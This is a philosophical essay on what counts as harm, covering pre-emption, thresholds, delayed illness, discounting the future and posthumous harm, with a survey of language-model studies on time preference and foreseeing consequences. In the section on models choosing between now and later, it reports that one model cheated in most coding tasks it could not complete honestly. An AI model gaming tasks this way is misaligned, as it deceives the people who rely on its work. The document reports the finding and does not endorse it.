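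But this reply has difficulty with a case in which an angry man in a bar hits someone with poor eyesight and makes that person's eyesight worse. He didn't cause his victim to be visually impaired either. To count this as a harm, Harman adds another condition, which she words in two ways: worsening a bad state the person was already in, or causing a particular bad state rather than a better one. Both wordings bring back a comparison. She can accept this, since she never said comparisons are always irrelevant, but Johansson and Risberg complain that her conditions don't give an account of what harming is.

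Gardner (2014) also finds the non-comparative account inadequate, but still hopes to use harm to explain why some choices about future people are wrong. One compromise, which Gardner has since elaborated, is that an act harms someone if it causes a state they would have been better off without. This helps with the stolen golf clubs, because Alice causes Bob to be without his clubs, and he would be better off with them, even though Eve was waiting to take them.

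Johansson and Risberg give a counterexample to the simplest version of this compromise. A hundred fans are queuing to cure Batman of a disease. The first ninety-nine have identical pills, and the last has one that tastes of strawberries and would leave him slightly happier. The first fan cures him. We can suppose that if Batman had ended up at any other level of well-being, it would most likely have been because he got the strawberry pill, which would have made him slightly better off. This version of the compromise therefore implies that the first fan harmed Batman by curing him.

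### Setting a minimum

A threshold view sets a minimum level and counts falling short of it as a harm. Lukas Meyer argued for such a view in a 2003 essay on past and future people. Rabenberg sketches a detailed version, which he then rejects. It gives each component of well-being, perhaps bodily health, intelligence and friendship, an "acceptability threshold". Anyone below the threshold for any component is in a bad state and so suffers a harm. The thresholds might vary with a person's projects and stage of life.

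A broken arm passes this test because it takes the victim below any sensible minimum for bodily health, even if the victim is unconscious or has no desires.

Losses from a high starting point are harder cases. A billionaire who loses a thousand dollars is still extremely well off, and a genius whose brain injury leaves them with average intelligence isn't badly off in that respect. Rabenberg thinks both have suffered harm. Shiffrin disagrees about the billionaire, and is troubled that a theory might count every redistribution of undeserved wealth as harming the rich. Rabenberg would rather say that redistribution does harm them, but perhaps justifiably. Part of this dispute seems to be about politics.

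It is also unclear where to put the threshold. Suppose it is at 50 on a health scale from 0 to 100. An injury that takes an athlete from 95 to 55 is then harmless, while a mild infection that takes a frail person from 51 to 49 is a harm. Raising the threshold to 60 would make the athlete's injury a harm, but the frail person would then be suffering a harm even before the infection.

One natural place for the line is zero well-being, below which things are bad for a person and not merely less good. Unruh (2024), in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm*, states the non-comparative account as the view that suffering a harm means suffering negative well-being. If this applied only to a life as a whole, a broken arm in a happy life would not be a harm. It makes more sense to apply it to parts of a life, such as the weeks of pain, but then the account is close to a list of bad states again.

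People can also move towards the threshold without reaching it. In one of Rabenberg's cases, a magician replaces a torn-off arm with a mediocre one that often falls asleep and hurts when lifted. The magician has caused a bad state, but has surely not harmed anyone. Harman could say that the person was already disabled, so the magician didn't cause the disability. But the pain is new, so this reply doesn't account for it. Rabenberg concludes that whether someone has suffered a harm depends both on how good or bad their state is and on something like how it came about.

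Some of these problems disappear if harm can take two forms. Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* proposes that people suffer a harm if they are either worse off or badly off. In the later paper, "worse off" means worse off than before. The billionaire and the genius are worse off than before. Someone born with a painful condition was never better off, but is badly off.

Some cases can still fall outside both halves of the hybrid view. Johansson and Risberg describe a mother who drugs a child recovering from a long illness, so that some of his symptoms become permanent. He is no worse off than he was before the drug, but he is worse off than he would have been without it. Unless the remaining symptoms are bad enough to count as harm in themselves, neither half seems to apply, though the mother obviously harmed him.

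### Changes inside the victim

In *Harm, Change, and Time* (2012), Christopher Belshaw defines harm as either undergoing an adverse intrinsic change or being prevented from enjoying a beneficial one. An intrinsic change is a change in the person, such as a fracture or a fit of despair. A relational change affects only how the person stands to other things. For example, a man becomes an uncle when his sister gives birth abroad, but nothing in him changes until he hears the news. Belshaw holds that relational changes alone do not harm anyone.

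A broken arm is an intrinsic change for the worse, and so is death, which he regards as a straightforward harm to the person who dies. Events after a person's death don't count as such changes, because they can't change the person at all.

Slander that the victim never discovers is the awkward case for Belshaw's account. Suppose a neighbour spreads a false story that a teacher once stole from a charity. People think less of the teacher, but they are as polite as ever, and the teacher never finds out. Belshaw says this is not a harm, except perhaps in contrived cases. It would presumably be different if the story kept the teacher from getting a promotion that would have made them happier, since that would prevent a good change. So the account makes slander harmless only when it leaves the victim's condition just as it would have been.

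Many people will still feel that something bad has happened to the teacher. Desire theorists can explain why, if the teacher wanted to be respected. Johansson and Risberg give a simpler example, in which Robin strongly desires not to wear synthetic fibres but wears them anyway, with no further effects. If it is bad in itself to have one's desires frustrated, wearing the clothes harms Robin without changing anything inside him. Belshaw can agree that events may thwart a person's interests but deny that this alone amounts to harm. That sounds reasonable about clothes, but less so about a spouse's thirty-year affair, where some would say that the deceived partner never had the marriage they valued.

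The part about preventing good changes also raises a familiar question. If Batman keeps golf clubs that he might have given to Robin, does he prevent Robin from enjoying them? Perhaps not, because keeping one's own things doesn't seem to prevent anything. But then the account needs to distinguish preventing a benefit from failing to provide one.

### Wronging without harming

Someone who thinks the slander did the teacher no harm can still condemn the neighbour, and even say the neighbour wronged the teacher in particular. Joel Feinberg held that one person wrongs another when he violates the other's right through unjustifiable and inexcusable conduct. Rahul Kumar holds that we wrong someone when we fail to treat them as a person to whom we owe justification. Neither definition requires the victim to be worse off or in pain.

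Suppose a drunk driver narrowly misses a pedestrian, who doesn't notice and walks on unhurt. It seems clear that the driver wronged the pedestrian, but much less clear that the driver harmed them, unless being put at risk is itself a harm. *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm* addresses that question. David McCarthy has argued that people can owe compensation for imposing a risk even when they harm nobody.

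Someone can also be harmed without being wronged, as when a rival fairly beats them to a job and leaves them much worse off. The billionaire's loss can be the same size whether a thief took the money or it fell out of a pocket. Rabenberg thinks that theft adds a wrong but doesn't change the harm.

This gives critics of Shiffrin another explanation of the falling gold. The donor risked other people's safety without asking them, so he wronged the islander he hit, and arguably also those he missed. His conduct can be wrong even if the flight harmed nobody on balance. This explains well why the donor should apologize, but anyone who uses it needs to say which rights people have and why. If a right exists partly because violating it is bad for its holder, the question of harm comes up again.

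### Doing without the word

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley proposes that ethics should give up the concept. He sets seven standards for an account of harm, which Rabenberg lists and mostly accepts:

- It should fit the clear cases.
- It should allow for victims and causes of different kinds.
- It should not assume that harming is wrong.
- It should identify what all harms have in common.
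- It should not presuppose a particular theory of well-being.
- It should make harm something worth caring about when planning one's own life.
- It should make sense of special moral rules against causing harm.

Bradley thinks every existing account of harm fails. Johansson and Risberg quote him as saying that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and should "go the way of phlogiston", a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. He also thinks people's moral opinions distort their judgments about harm, because people are more likely to call an act harmful if they think it is wrong.

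Giving up the concept of harm does not imply that breaking people's arms is acceptable. Bradley thinks moral claims should be stated in other terms. A broken arm hurts, keeps the person from working and leaves them worse off, and we can include these effects in a moral theory without calling them harms. The proposal is also attractive in awkward cases. Robin has fewer golf clubs than he might have had, and Batman did nothing to him except keep his own property. Once we know this, it isn't obvious what we would learn by finding out whether Batman harmed him.

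Alastair Norcross takes a less drastic position. He thinks an act can leave someone better off than one alternative would and worse off than another, and that claims about harm depend on which alternative the context makes relevant. Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the ordinary view against him. Johansson and Risberg argue that "harm" doesn't behave like words that clearly depend on context. A man of 190 centimetres may be tall among his colleagues but not among basketball players, while a mosquito bite is still harmful even when the conversation has been about death.

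They reply to Bradley that even if every existing account fails, it doesn't follow that harm is a jumble of unrelated conditions. Some accounts fail because they count too many things as harms, and adding alternative conditions would only make this worse. They also think theorists should welcome the news that moral opinions influence judgments about harm, because theorists can then discount the affected judgments when these conflict with a good account. That is true, but theorists need some way to tell which judgments are affected. Otherwise, they can too easily discount the inconvenient ones.

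Their own proposal is that harming someone simply means adversely affecting their well-being. Joe's punch can adversely affect Steve even though Bill was about to hit him, just as a stock market crash can adversely affect the economy even if another disaster would have done equal damage. The proposal also doesn't settle cases where it is unclear whether someone is harmed. Suppose the Joker will be equally annoyed by anything the Riddler says or by his silence, and the Riddler stays silent. It is hard to tell whether this harms the Joker, and just as hard to tell whether it adversely affects his well-being.

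This account is plausible, perhaps because it leaves so much unexplained. Johansson and Risberg don't analyse what it is to affect something adversely, and they concede that their account is in some sense less informative than its rivals. They also suspect that events affect things adversely for different reasons in different cases, sometimes because of what the event caused and sometimes because of what would otherwise have happened. Bradley might object that this only renames the jumble. Johansson and Risberg would answer that murder can take many forms, including poisoning and pushing someone out of an aeroplane, without being a jumble. *Doing Away with Skepticism about Harm* (2025) examines a wider range of sceptical claims, including that the concept is defective and that harm is morally insignificant, and concludes that none of them makes a good case for scepticism.

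### What there would be to learn

If Bradley is right, a language model could still learn to use the word "harm" much as people do. But it might do this by learning several patterns that usually occur together, such as injury, loss, thwarted wishes and blame. In a case like undiscovered slander, only some of these are present, and the model's answer might depend on which pattern the wording of the question emphasized. More training text wouldn't necessarily fix this, because the people who wrote the text would have no single concept of harm for the model to learn.

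If Johansson and Risberg are right, there is one concept of harm but probably no short rule for applying it, so a model would need many kinds of examples. Harman's concept would be hard to learn from ordinary text, since few writers describe a life-saving operation as harming the patient.

Developers could follow Bradley's advice and train models to avoid particular effects, such as pain, injury, lost money and deception, without asking whether each is a harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude already partly does this with its lists of harms and considerations. Someone would still have to decide whether to list undiscovered slander, and whether a hardship counts when the person who suffers it could not have existed without it.

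## When the injury comes long after the act

The Dust is the least disputed of the four hard cases. On the comparative account, the builder harmed the worker, who would have stayed healthy without that week of cutting boards. Disease is also on Harman's list of bad states, and it is the kind of change inside a person that Belshaw requires. The thirty-year delay does not affect any of these verdicts.

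A long delay gives other events time to interfere. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, imagines a drunk driver who causes a crash in which someone loses a leg. A year later war breaks out, and without the injury the victim would have had to fight and would have died. The crash therefore saved the victim's life, so on the comparative account it was a benefit on balance. Parfit thinks the driver is still to blame, because blame depends on the effects people can predict, and the driver couldn't have predicted this one. If the worker's cough had kept them at home on the day a factory burned down, a comparative theorist might have to say that the dust did them good overall, though a list theorist could still count the illness as a harm.

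### Three dates

It is harder to say when the harm to the worker occurs. Suppose the worker inhales the powder in the first week, the damage becomes irreversible in year twenty, and the symptoms start in year thirty. The harm could occur at the time of the act, when the outcome becomes certain, or when the worker is worse off.

Julian Lamont defends the middle date for cases where someone loses a good. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on death, he thinks the harm occurs when an "ensuring event" settles that the person will not keep or get some good that was otherwise available. On this view, the harm of the worker's lost health occurs in year twenty. The entry's objection is that a flu victim is worse off during the illness, not from the moment of infection. For the same reason, most philosophers would say the worker's harm begins with the symptoms.

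Lamont could reply that he was discussing lost goods, whereas the flu adds something bad. But losses seem to work in the same way. If someone is under sedation during a joyful occasion, it is natural to say that they are worse off while the others are celebrating, not at the moment when the drug took effect. (Death is harder to date, because its victim may not exist at any later time.)

When the harm begins also depends on the theory of well-being. A hedonist has to say that it begins with the symptoms, but a desire theorist might say that the worker, who wanted healthy lungs, was worse off as soon as the damage began.

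We can still call the builder's act harmful. The encyclopedia distinguishes what is bad for a person overall from what is bad for them at a particular time. Having a tooth drilled, for example, is bad during the appointment but good overall. The week of cutting boards could have been good for the worker at the time, if the pay was good, but bad overall. So if someone asks a language model whether the worker suffered harm that week, "yes" is defensible if the question is about the act, and "no" is defensible if it is about how the worker was doing at the time.

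### Victims not yet conceived, and other people's choices

The worker is alive throughout, but the victim of a delayed harm may not exist yet when the act occurs. In one of Parfit's examples, someone leaves a man-trap on their land, and ten years later it maims a five-year-old. The comparative account handles this case easily, because the child would have existed anyway, uninjured. Dating the harm to the injury helps here too, because the child exists by then but did not exist when the owner set the trap.

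Parfit extends the delay to two centuries in the case of the Nuclear Technician, who is too lazy to check a tank of buried waste. Radiation leaks out and kills or injures thousands of people. Parfit assumes that the same people would have been born whether or not the technician checked the tank, so not checking it was clearly worse for the victims.

The argument depends heavily on that assumption. Parfit also notes that a British miners' strike in 1974 closed down television an hour early and so affected the timing of thousands of conceptions. A technician who got home late after checking a tank might change the timing of one, and the effects could spread over two hundred years. If they did, the victims might owe their existence to the technician's laziness, and the case would resemble the Early Child rather than the Dust. The man-trap is a cleaner example because less time passes in which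 it could affect who is born.

The illness can also depend on someone else's decision. Suppose the builder knew nothing, but a supplier sold the boards knowing that the powder was dangerous. The worker is still worse off than if the supplier had refused to sell them, unless the builder would have bought the same boards elsewhere, which is the pre-emption problem again.

The biggest change is in how we divide responsibility. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance for Claude that distinguishes causing harm directly from helping a human who then causes it, though it adds that being a distant cause isn't good either. Whether someone else's choice leads to the injury is separate from how long the injury takes to appear. Someone who bribes a bouncer to hit a customer acts through another person's choice, but the bruise appears almost at once. The dust takes thirty years to cause illness,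 without anyone making a further choice.

### Whether later harm counts for less

The builder might accept all of this and still say that an illness in thirty years matters less than one tomorrow. One possible reason is that the later illness may never happen, because the worker could die of something else first or doctors could find a cure. That reason is about uncertainty, and it would apply equally to an uncertain injury next week. Pure discounting, by contrast, gives a later harm less weight merely because it is later, even if it is certain to happen.

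In an essay on rationality and time, Parfit (1984) writes that on all plausible theories of self-interest, we should "discount for uncertainty, but not for mere remoteness". William Grey uses the name "Principle of Chronological Impartiality" for the similar idea that distance in time is no better a reason than distance in space for disregarding other people's interests.

Suppose the illness would have a badness of 100 if it happened today, and the dust has a 40% chance of causing it in thirty years. With a yearly rate of pure discounting *r*, its weight now is:

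0.4 × 100 / (1 + r)³⁰

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives two annual discount rates to try. Adults discount the future by about 33% a year on average, though estimates are very uncertain and people tend to be less patient about health than about money. Macroeconomic models typically use about 5%.

| Yearly rate of pure discounting | Weight of the illness now |
|---|---|
| 0% | 40 |
| 5% | 9.3 |
| 33% | 0.008 |

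Uncertainty alone reduces the weight from 100 to 40, and pure discounting accounts for the rest of the drop. At a 5% discount rate, one death today outweighs about 17,000 certain deaths two centuries from now, the time span in the Nuclear Technician case.

Some discounting is sensible for money, because money set aside now can earn interest and pay for treatment later, but that doesn't make the illness itself any less bad. The 33% is also doubtful as a rate of *pure* discounting. *The Paradox of Doom* suggests that evolution favoured some short-sightedness because the future was unpredictable. If so, people's impatience may already include an allowance for uncertainty, and multiplying by the 40% as well would count that uncertainty twice.

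Parfit (1984) gives a more interesting defence of discounting in *Reasons and Persons*, challenging Henry Sidgwick's view that a rational person cares equally about every part of their future. Parfit agrees that distance in time alone is no reason to care less. But people usually have weaker psychological connections to themselves in forty years than to themselves tomorrow, and Parfit thinks it can be rational to care less for that reason. So a boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later, is not necessarily irrational.

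This doesn't excuse the builder, whose concern for the worker never depended on a psychological connection between them. It doesn't excuse the boy either. Parfit thinks we should treat the boy's future self rather like another person, and that it is wrong to impose the risk of an early and painful death on anyone.

### Models choosing between now and later

Researchers have mostly studied how language models weigh the present against the future by offering them imaginary money. A common test, the Kirby questionnaire, has 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later, such as $11 today or $30 in a week. Researchers estimate a discount rate *k* from the answers, and a sum *A* received after *D* days is worth A / (1 + kD) today. For example, $100 in thirty days is worth about $72 today at *k* = 0.013, which is about the human average in one comparison, and about $87 at *k* =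 0.005.

Early results suggested that models were impatient. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that every model it tested discounted later money more steeply than humans do. But Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates three to eight times lower than the human rate. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave the questionnaire to seven newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and all were patient by default.

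This patience changes easily with the prompt. When Ozer and Nti told the models that they were under pressure, the discount rate *k* rose 2.8-fold in new conversations and 12.6-fold when the same sentence came after the model had already answered. A description of repeated failure and criticism, without the word "pressure", had little effect. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models mostly took the repeated question as a request for a different answer. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues also found that some reasoning models chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future.

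This may not apply to harm, since nobody gets hurt in these choices. Questionnaire answers can also be a poor guide to action. When Ozer and Nti described 200 dilemmas to GPT-5.6 Sol, it never chose the dishonest or harmful shortcut, but it cheated in 103 of 120 coding tasks that it could not complete honestly.

Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, come closer to the question by having models estimate other people's welfare. For each of a hundred invented voters, a model scored how well the voter would do under each side of a policy vote, in some versions over six successive five-year periods. The experimenters multiplied each period's score by a further factor of α, so a value near 1 gives later years almost full weight. (A 5% yearly discount corresponds to about 0.78.)

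Giving more weight to the long term brought the votes closer to expert opinion on subjects such as vaccines and carbon emissions. On contested policies, it also brought them closer to the model's own opinions. Agreement with GPT-4o's default position was 63% when the model only predicted how each person would vote, and 83% when it gave more weight to the long term. The expert positions were also the models' default positions, so the closer match with experts might reflect the same bias rather than better foresight. Any model asked to judge delayed effects has this problem, because there are few facts yet to correct its opinions.

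### Whether models foresee the harm

A model that treats a distant illness as seriously as an immediate one can still fail to predict it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to improve models' foresight by simulating what might happen if people followed the models' advice.

Their system starts with a user's request and a model's draft reply. A second model lists events that the advice might cause, then events that those might cause, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a timescale of days, months or years. The system picks out the most likely and most serious events, identifies groups of people they would affect, and generates the concerns those groups might have. The first model then rewrites its reply using this feedback. Sun and colleagues also trained models on the rewritten replies, so that the simulation wouldn't have to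 be run every time.

In the main experiment, Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, a small open model, gave the advice, and GPT-4o-mini predicted the consequences. The comparison methods were step-by-step reasoning, choosing the best of several replies, and a debate between several copies of a model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the simulation beat the debate method in 92%, 76% and 54% of cases on three existing safety tests. The lowest figure came from a test with long stories designed to hide a harmful request. These tests mostly concern openly harmful requests or attempts to disguise them, so they provide little evidence about delayed injuries.

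Sun and colleagues made a new set of 100 requests that look harmless but could have bad consequences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote them, and human annotators checked them. The task is to recognise which requests are indirectly harmful, so the reported gain of "over 20%" is in classification accuracy, not in the amount of harm prevented. Sun and colleagues don't say whether they mean percentage points or a relative increase. Starting from 50% accuracy, a gain of 20 percentage points would give 70%, while a relative increase of 20% would give 60%. The difference matters because, with only 100 requests, the margin of error on scores like these is nearly ten percentage points either way.

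The annotators saw possible long-term consequences drafted by a language model before they labeled each request as harmful or not. The system being tested also uses a language model to predict consequences, so the labels may favor it on harms that such models readily predict. The scenarios also don't separate delay from dependence on other people's choices, so a high score wouldn't show which of these a model can handle.

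Sun and colleagues also tried a request based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which an engineer asks for software that detects an emissions test and adjusts the engine. The model's draft explained how to do it. After the simulation predicted an investigation and a public outcry, the model advised strongly against the plan. The request left out the year and all names, but GPT-4o-mini may well have recognised the scandal. Sun and colleagues highlight the legal and reputational risks to the company, not illness among people who breathe the fumes.

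Failures of cause and effect made up 71.6% of the mistakes examined in the simulated chains of events, and timing errors only 5.4%. These figures are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often the simulation goes wrong.

A larger test suggests that models often fail to mention dangers they can recognize. *OOD-MMSafe* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired 455 innocent-sounding questions with pictures that reveal a hazard. GPT-5.1 missed the hazard in 34.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 29.7%. Rewriting the questions to make the user openly malicious reduced these rates to 1.5% and 3.5%. Keeping the original questions but adding a relevant safety policy reduced them to 7.7% and 9.2%.

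Wen and colleagues chose cases that leading models got wrong, so these rates don't measure how often models miss hazards in ordinary use. Both companies have also released newer models since. The improvement with a safety policy is more informative, because the policy made the models look for dangers they could evidently recognise. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025) describes a similar weakness, "consequence-blindness", in which models respond more to alarming words than to what would happen if they complied. But the hazards in these pictures generally follow soon after the action, so a model that spots them could still miss an illness that takes thirty years to appear.

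Conversations with a model can also cause delayed harm. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for models that serve people's well-being, gives regret, entrenched beliefs and gradual over-reliance as examples. These can build up over many sessions, so tests of a single session tend to miss them. Raters who compare two replies have a similar difficulty, and they also tend to worry more about imminent harm. If the worker had asked a chatbot whether to wear a mask, a rater would have to know what the powder does to lungs over thirty years to see what was wrong with the reply "no need".

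## Whether events after death can harm the dead

The writer in the Manuscript case is dead when the executor burns the novels, unlike the worker in the Dust case, who falls ill only after decades but is alive to suffer the illness. In *Posthumous Harm*, Heathwood (2025) suspects that most people would deny that anything can harm us after we die. Yet many people also think it wrong to slander the dead, ignore their wills or take their organs against their wishes, and one natural explanation is that these acts harm the dead.

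Philosophers often approach this question through an older one, whether death itself is bad for the person who dies. Someone can consistently believe that death is bad for a writer but that burning the writer's papers afterward is not. Both debates assume that there is no afterlife, since a writer who could watch from one could suffer in the ordinary way.

### Epicurus's argument

The Greek philosopher Epicurus wrote that "death is nothing to us", because while we exist death has not come, and once it has come we no longer exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs his reasoning in detail. In a shorter form, it has five premises:

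1. Only pleasant experiences are good for a person in themselves, and only painful experiences are bad.
2. Being dead is not an experience.
3. Something that is not good or bad in itself can be good or bad for a person only by making them have pleasant or painful experiences.
4. Being dead does not make anyone have experiences.
5. Nothing is good or bad for a person in any other way.

It follows that being dead is neither good nor bad for the person who dies.

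The argument is consistent with fearing a painful death, because dying, unlike being dead, can hurt. But it implies that dying peacefully in one's sleep at twenty is no misfortune, which is hard to believe.

A desire theorist rejects premise 1, because death can thwart a desire even if the person never feels any disappointment.

Thomas Nagel replies by rejecting premise 3. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, not because of anything it makes the patient feel. Similarly, death can be bad because it prevents good experiences. Philosophers call this the deprivation account, and it amounts to the comparative account of harm applied to whole lives. Even a hedonist can accept it, because it does not deny premise 1.

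In the encyclopedia's example, Hilda dies painlessly at 25 and would otherwise have had 25 good years followed by five bad ones. If a good year is worth 4 units of well-being and a bad year is worth −2, her death deprives her of 100 − 10 = 90 units. If she would instead have had 25 bad years and five good ones, those years would have been worth 20 − 50 = −30 units, so dying at 25 is better for her.

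Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, objected that nobody minds not having existed before birth, so nobody should mind not existing after death. One answer is that death ends the good thing that birth begins. Living longer would also let people continue their plans and attachments, whereas being born earlier would not have served any plan they have now.

### What the burning takes away

Death may have deprived the writer of years of good experience, but the executor did not, because the writer was already dead and had no experience left to lose. On the deprivation account, the executor therefore did not harm the writer in the Manuscript case, unless something besides experience counts.

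Suppose the writer's pleasures outweighed their pains by 60 units over a lifetime. On hedonism, the writer's total is 60 whatever the executor does. On a simple desire theory, suppose the writer's other desires contribute 50 units, and the wish for publication adds 10 if it comes true and subtracts 10 if it doesn't.

| What counts | Lifetime total if the executor publishes | Lifetime total if the executor burns | Harm |
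|---|---|---|---|
| Experiences only | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Satisfied and thwarted desires | 50 + 10 = 60 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 |

The size of the harm depends on the theory's details. If a thwarted desire counted as zero rather than as a loss, the harm would be 10. But under hedonism the harm is zero whatever numbers we choose, because the burning changes none of the writer's experiences.

An objective list theorist could find a harm too. Heathwood notes that a list that includes knowledge might also count false belief as bad. If the writer died believing that the executor would keep the promise, the burning makes that belief false.

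The main argument for taking posthumous harm seriously begins with living people who, like the slandered teacher, never find out what others did to them. Nagel's example is a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back. If this is bad for him, it is hard to see why it should matter whether he is ignorant because his friends are discreet or because he is dead. Aristotle reported that people in his day thought similarly about the dead.

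A hedonist will deny that the betrayal is bad for the man. But Heathwood points out that even someone who thinks it is bad for him can deny that the burning is bad for the writer, because the man exists during the betrayal and the writer does not exist during the burning. Under what Heathwood calls the Existence Requirement, something can be bad in itself for a person at a given time only if the person exists then. The person doesn't have to exist when the cause occurs, so the principle allows that Parfit's man-trap harms a child who is born after someone sets it and is later maimed by it.

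### The living person as the victim

George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg both proposed in 1984 that when someone burns a dead writer's unpublished novels, the victim is the writer as they were when alive. The living writer wanted the novels published, and the burning ensures that they never will be. Feinberg had earlier said that the victim was the interest itself, which outlives the writer. He abandoned this view as "a bizarre ontological reification" because it treated each interest as though it were a small person.

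The obvious objection to posthumous harm is that an event cannot affect the past. Heathwood answers with an example about smoking. Mia finishes a cigarette and announces that it is her last. Five years later she smokes another, so the earlier cigarette was not her last. The later cigarette settled whether her claim about the future was true, but it did not affect the earlier one.

In the same way, burning the novels makes it true that the writer's wish was not going to be fulfilled. Feinberg adds that this was true all along, although nobody could have known it. In *The Vulnerability of the Dead*, Scarre (2013) describes the backward connection as logical, not causal. Most criticisms about backward causation seem to miss this distinction.

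Scarre also gives two cases that support opposite conclusions. King Priam of Troy lived to see the Greeks destroy his city and kill his children. If he had died happy while their ships were still at sea, his life would still seem tragic, because everything he had built was about to be lost. The other case is Vin Gough, an imaginary painter who craves recognition, never gets it and dies miserable in a garret. Critics later decide that he was a genius, but it is hard to believe that this made his life go any better.

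Scarre thinks we judge Priam by his achievements and the painter Vin Gough by his misery, and that achievement and misery both belong to well-being. If Gough had worked confidently for posterity and cared little about sales, his later fame would seem better for him. This view is plausible, but a hedonist can say more simply that Gough never experienced his fame, and that we pity Priam because we know what he didn't.

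Desires that people no longer have are a more serious problem. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. By fifty he no longer wants to, and staying at home doesn't seem bad for him. Every wish about what happens after one's death is also gone by the time anyone can fulfil it.

Parfit answered that some desires are conditional on the person still having them later. People usually want to go for a walk tomorrow only if they will still feel like it, but nobody puts that condition on wanting a book published after their death. In reply, Heathwood supposes that the boy had insisted at six that he wanted the ride at fifty even if he no longer wanted it by then. Staying at home would still seem harmless. The boy's change of mind doesn't seem to explain why his case differs from that of a writer who died still wanting publication,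 because skipping the ride would seem just as harmless if he had lost the desire through a bump on the head.

### When the harm happens

The encyclopedia describes five answers to the question of when death makes a person worse off, and similar answers are available for the burning.

| When the harm happens | Why someone might say so | An objection |
|---|---|---|
| Before death | The person then has the desires that later events will thwart | How well someone is doing today does not seem to depend on the future |
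| At the death or the burning | The loss then becomes certain | The lost goods would have come later, just as flu symptoms come after the infection |
| Afterwards | The person would then have been enjoying the lost goods | Nobody is left to have a level of well-being, not even zero |
| At no definite time | The harm may have blurred edges, like the onset of baldness | Even a blurred period has to come before, during or after the event |
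| Timelessly | One life is worse than another at no particular date, just as 6 is always less than 7 | A headache is bad while it lasts, so harm to the dead would need a special rule |

Pitcher and Feinberg place the harm before death, when the writer had the wish. A few philosophers, including Harriet Baber, reject the Existence Requirement and say that the harm occurs when the wish is thwarted. Heathwood finds that this view leads to strange results in other cases. Fabienne, who has just become a fan of the Los Angeles Dodgers, learns that they played in the 2018 World Series and wants them to have won. They lost, so on this view she was worse off in 2018, before she cared about baseball.

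The timeless answer is more attractive if harm is a comparison between whole lives. The 20 units in the Manuscript example are the difference between two lifetime totals, which need not have a date. But a desire theorist still has to explain how the total came to be lower. If well-being accumulates over time, the missing units presumably belong to the years when the writer had the wish, which is the answer in the first row.

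### Taylor, Belshaw and the word "harm"

In *Death, Posthumous Harm, and Bioethics*, James Stacey Taylor agrees with Epicurus that death does not harm the person who dies. He also denies that later events can affect the dead, and concludes that nobody can harm or wrong them. He applies this view to medicine, including the question of when doctors may take organs from dead bodies.

Taylor accepts the story about Mia's cigarette. According to Heathwood, Taylor thinks defenders of posthumous harm still have to show that harm can work in the same way as the truth of a claim. Heathwood answers that they need only one more principle, that having a thwarted desire is bad for a person at the time they have it. This principle doesn't require a cause to act on the past. But Taylor can reject it, and so can anyone who thinks, like Christopher Belshaw, that harm involves a person's inner condition.

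Belshaw considers a scientist who spends years looking for a cure for lung cancer and dies before someone else finds it. He grants that she had an interest in a cure, but denies that the discovery was in *her* interests. He also says that an author's experience is the same whether their book fails or succeeds after their death. Scarre objects that this assumes only experience matters, which is the point in dispute. Belshaw could also say that the cure was good for patients and had little to do with the scientist's own life. That reply works less well for the author, who wanted the world to read their own books.

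The disagreement may partly be about what "harm" means. Fred Feldman suspected that an event could be bad for someone who no longer exists without harming them, and Heathwood develops the point. If harm means becoming worse off than before, a dead person can't suffer it, because the dead have no level of well-being to compare with the earlier one. The writer's life might still have gone worse because of the burning. Anyone who cares about the writer would then have the same reason to object, whether or not we call the burning a harm.

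Philosophers also disagree about whether the executor wronged the writer. Ernest Partridge thinks we can wrong the dead but not harm them. Taylor denies both, but allows for wrongdoing that merely *refers* to a dead person. Scarre thinks Partridge's position is unstable, because a wrong seems to need a victim as much as a harm does. In both cases, Scarre argues, the victim should be the person as they were when alive. These views make reactions to the Manuscript case hard to interpret, because when a person or a language model calls the burning harmful, that judgment might only reflect the broken promise.

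### Many small harms

In *Posthumous Repugnancy* (2022), Benjamin Kultgen argues that accepting the possibility of posthumous harm has an unacceptable consequence. In his example, Rosa lives happily to a hundred and achieves everything she set out to do. She has one weak desire about the future, that people will say only good things about her. After her death, her neighbours start a cult that regards her as the Antichrist and insults her every day, though nobody else ever hears of it.

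Suppose Rosa's life was worth 1,000 units and each insult reduces that value by a hundredth of a unit. At one insult a day, the harm cancels out the value of her whole life after 100,000 days, or about 274 years. If the cult lasts longer than that, her life was not worth living, although she enjoyed nearly all of it. Dating the harm to her lifetime doesn't help, because her life then stops being worth living when she forms the desire, which is at least as strange.

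One reply is that a single desire can only be thwarted once. Kultgen answers with an example of two men who want their partners to be faithful. Michael's partner kisses someone else once, while Dwight's has an affair lasting years. Neither man finds out. If undiscovered infidelity harms people at all, Dwight is surely harmed more than Michael, so thwarting the same desire repeatedly must add to the harm.

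Another reply is that any amount of good in life outweighs any amount of harm after death. But then the slightest inconvenience to the executor would matter more than anything that happened to the writer's novels, and the idea of posthumous harm would hardly be worth defending. A defender could say that each new insult matters less than the one before, or that insults stop counting after some number. Kultgen finds this arbitrary, because the insults are all alike and Rosa is no more aware of the first than of the last.

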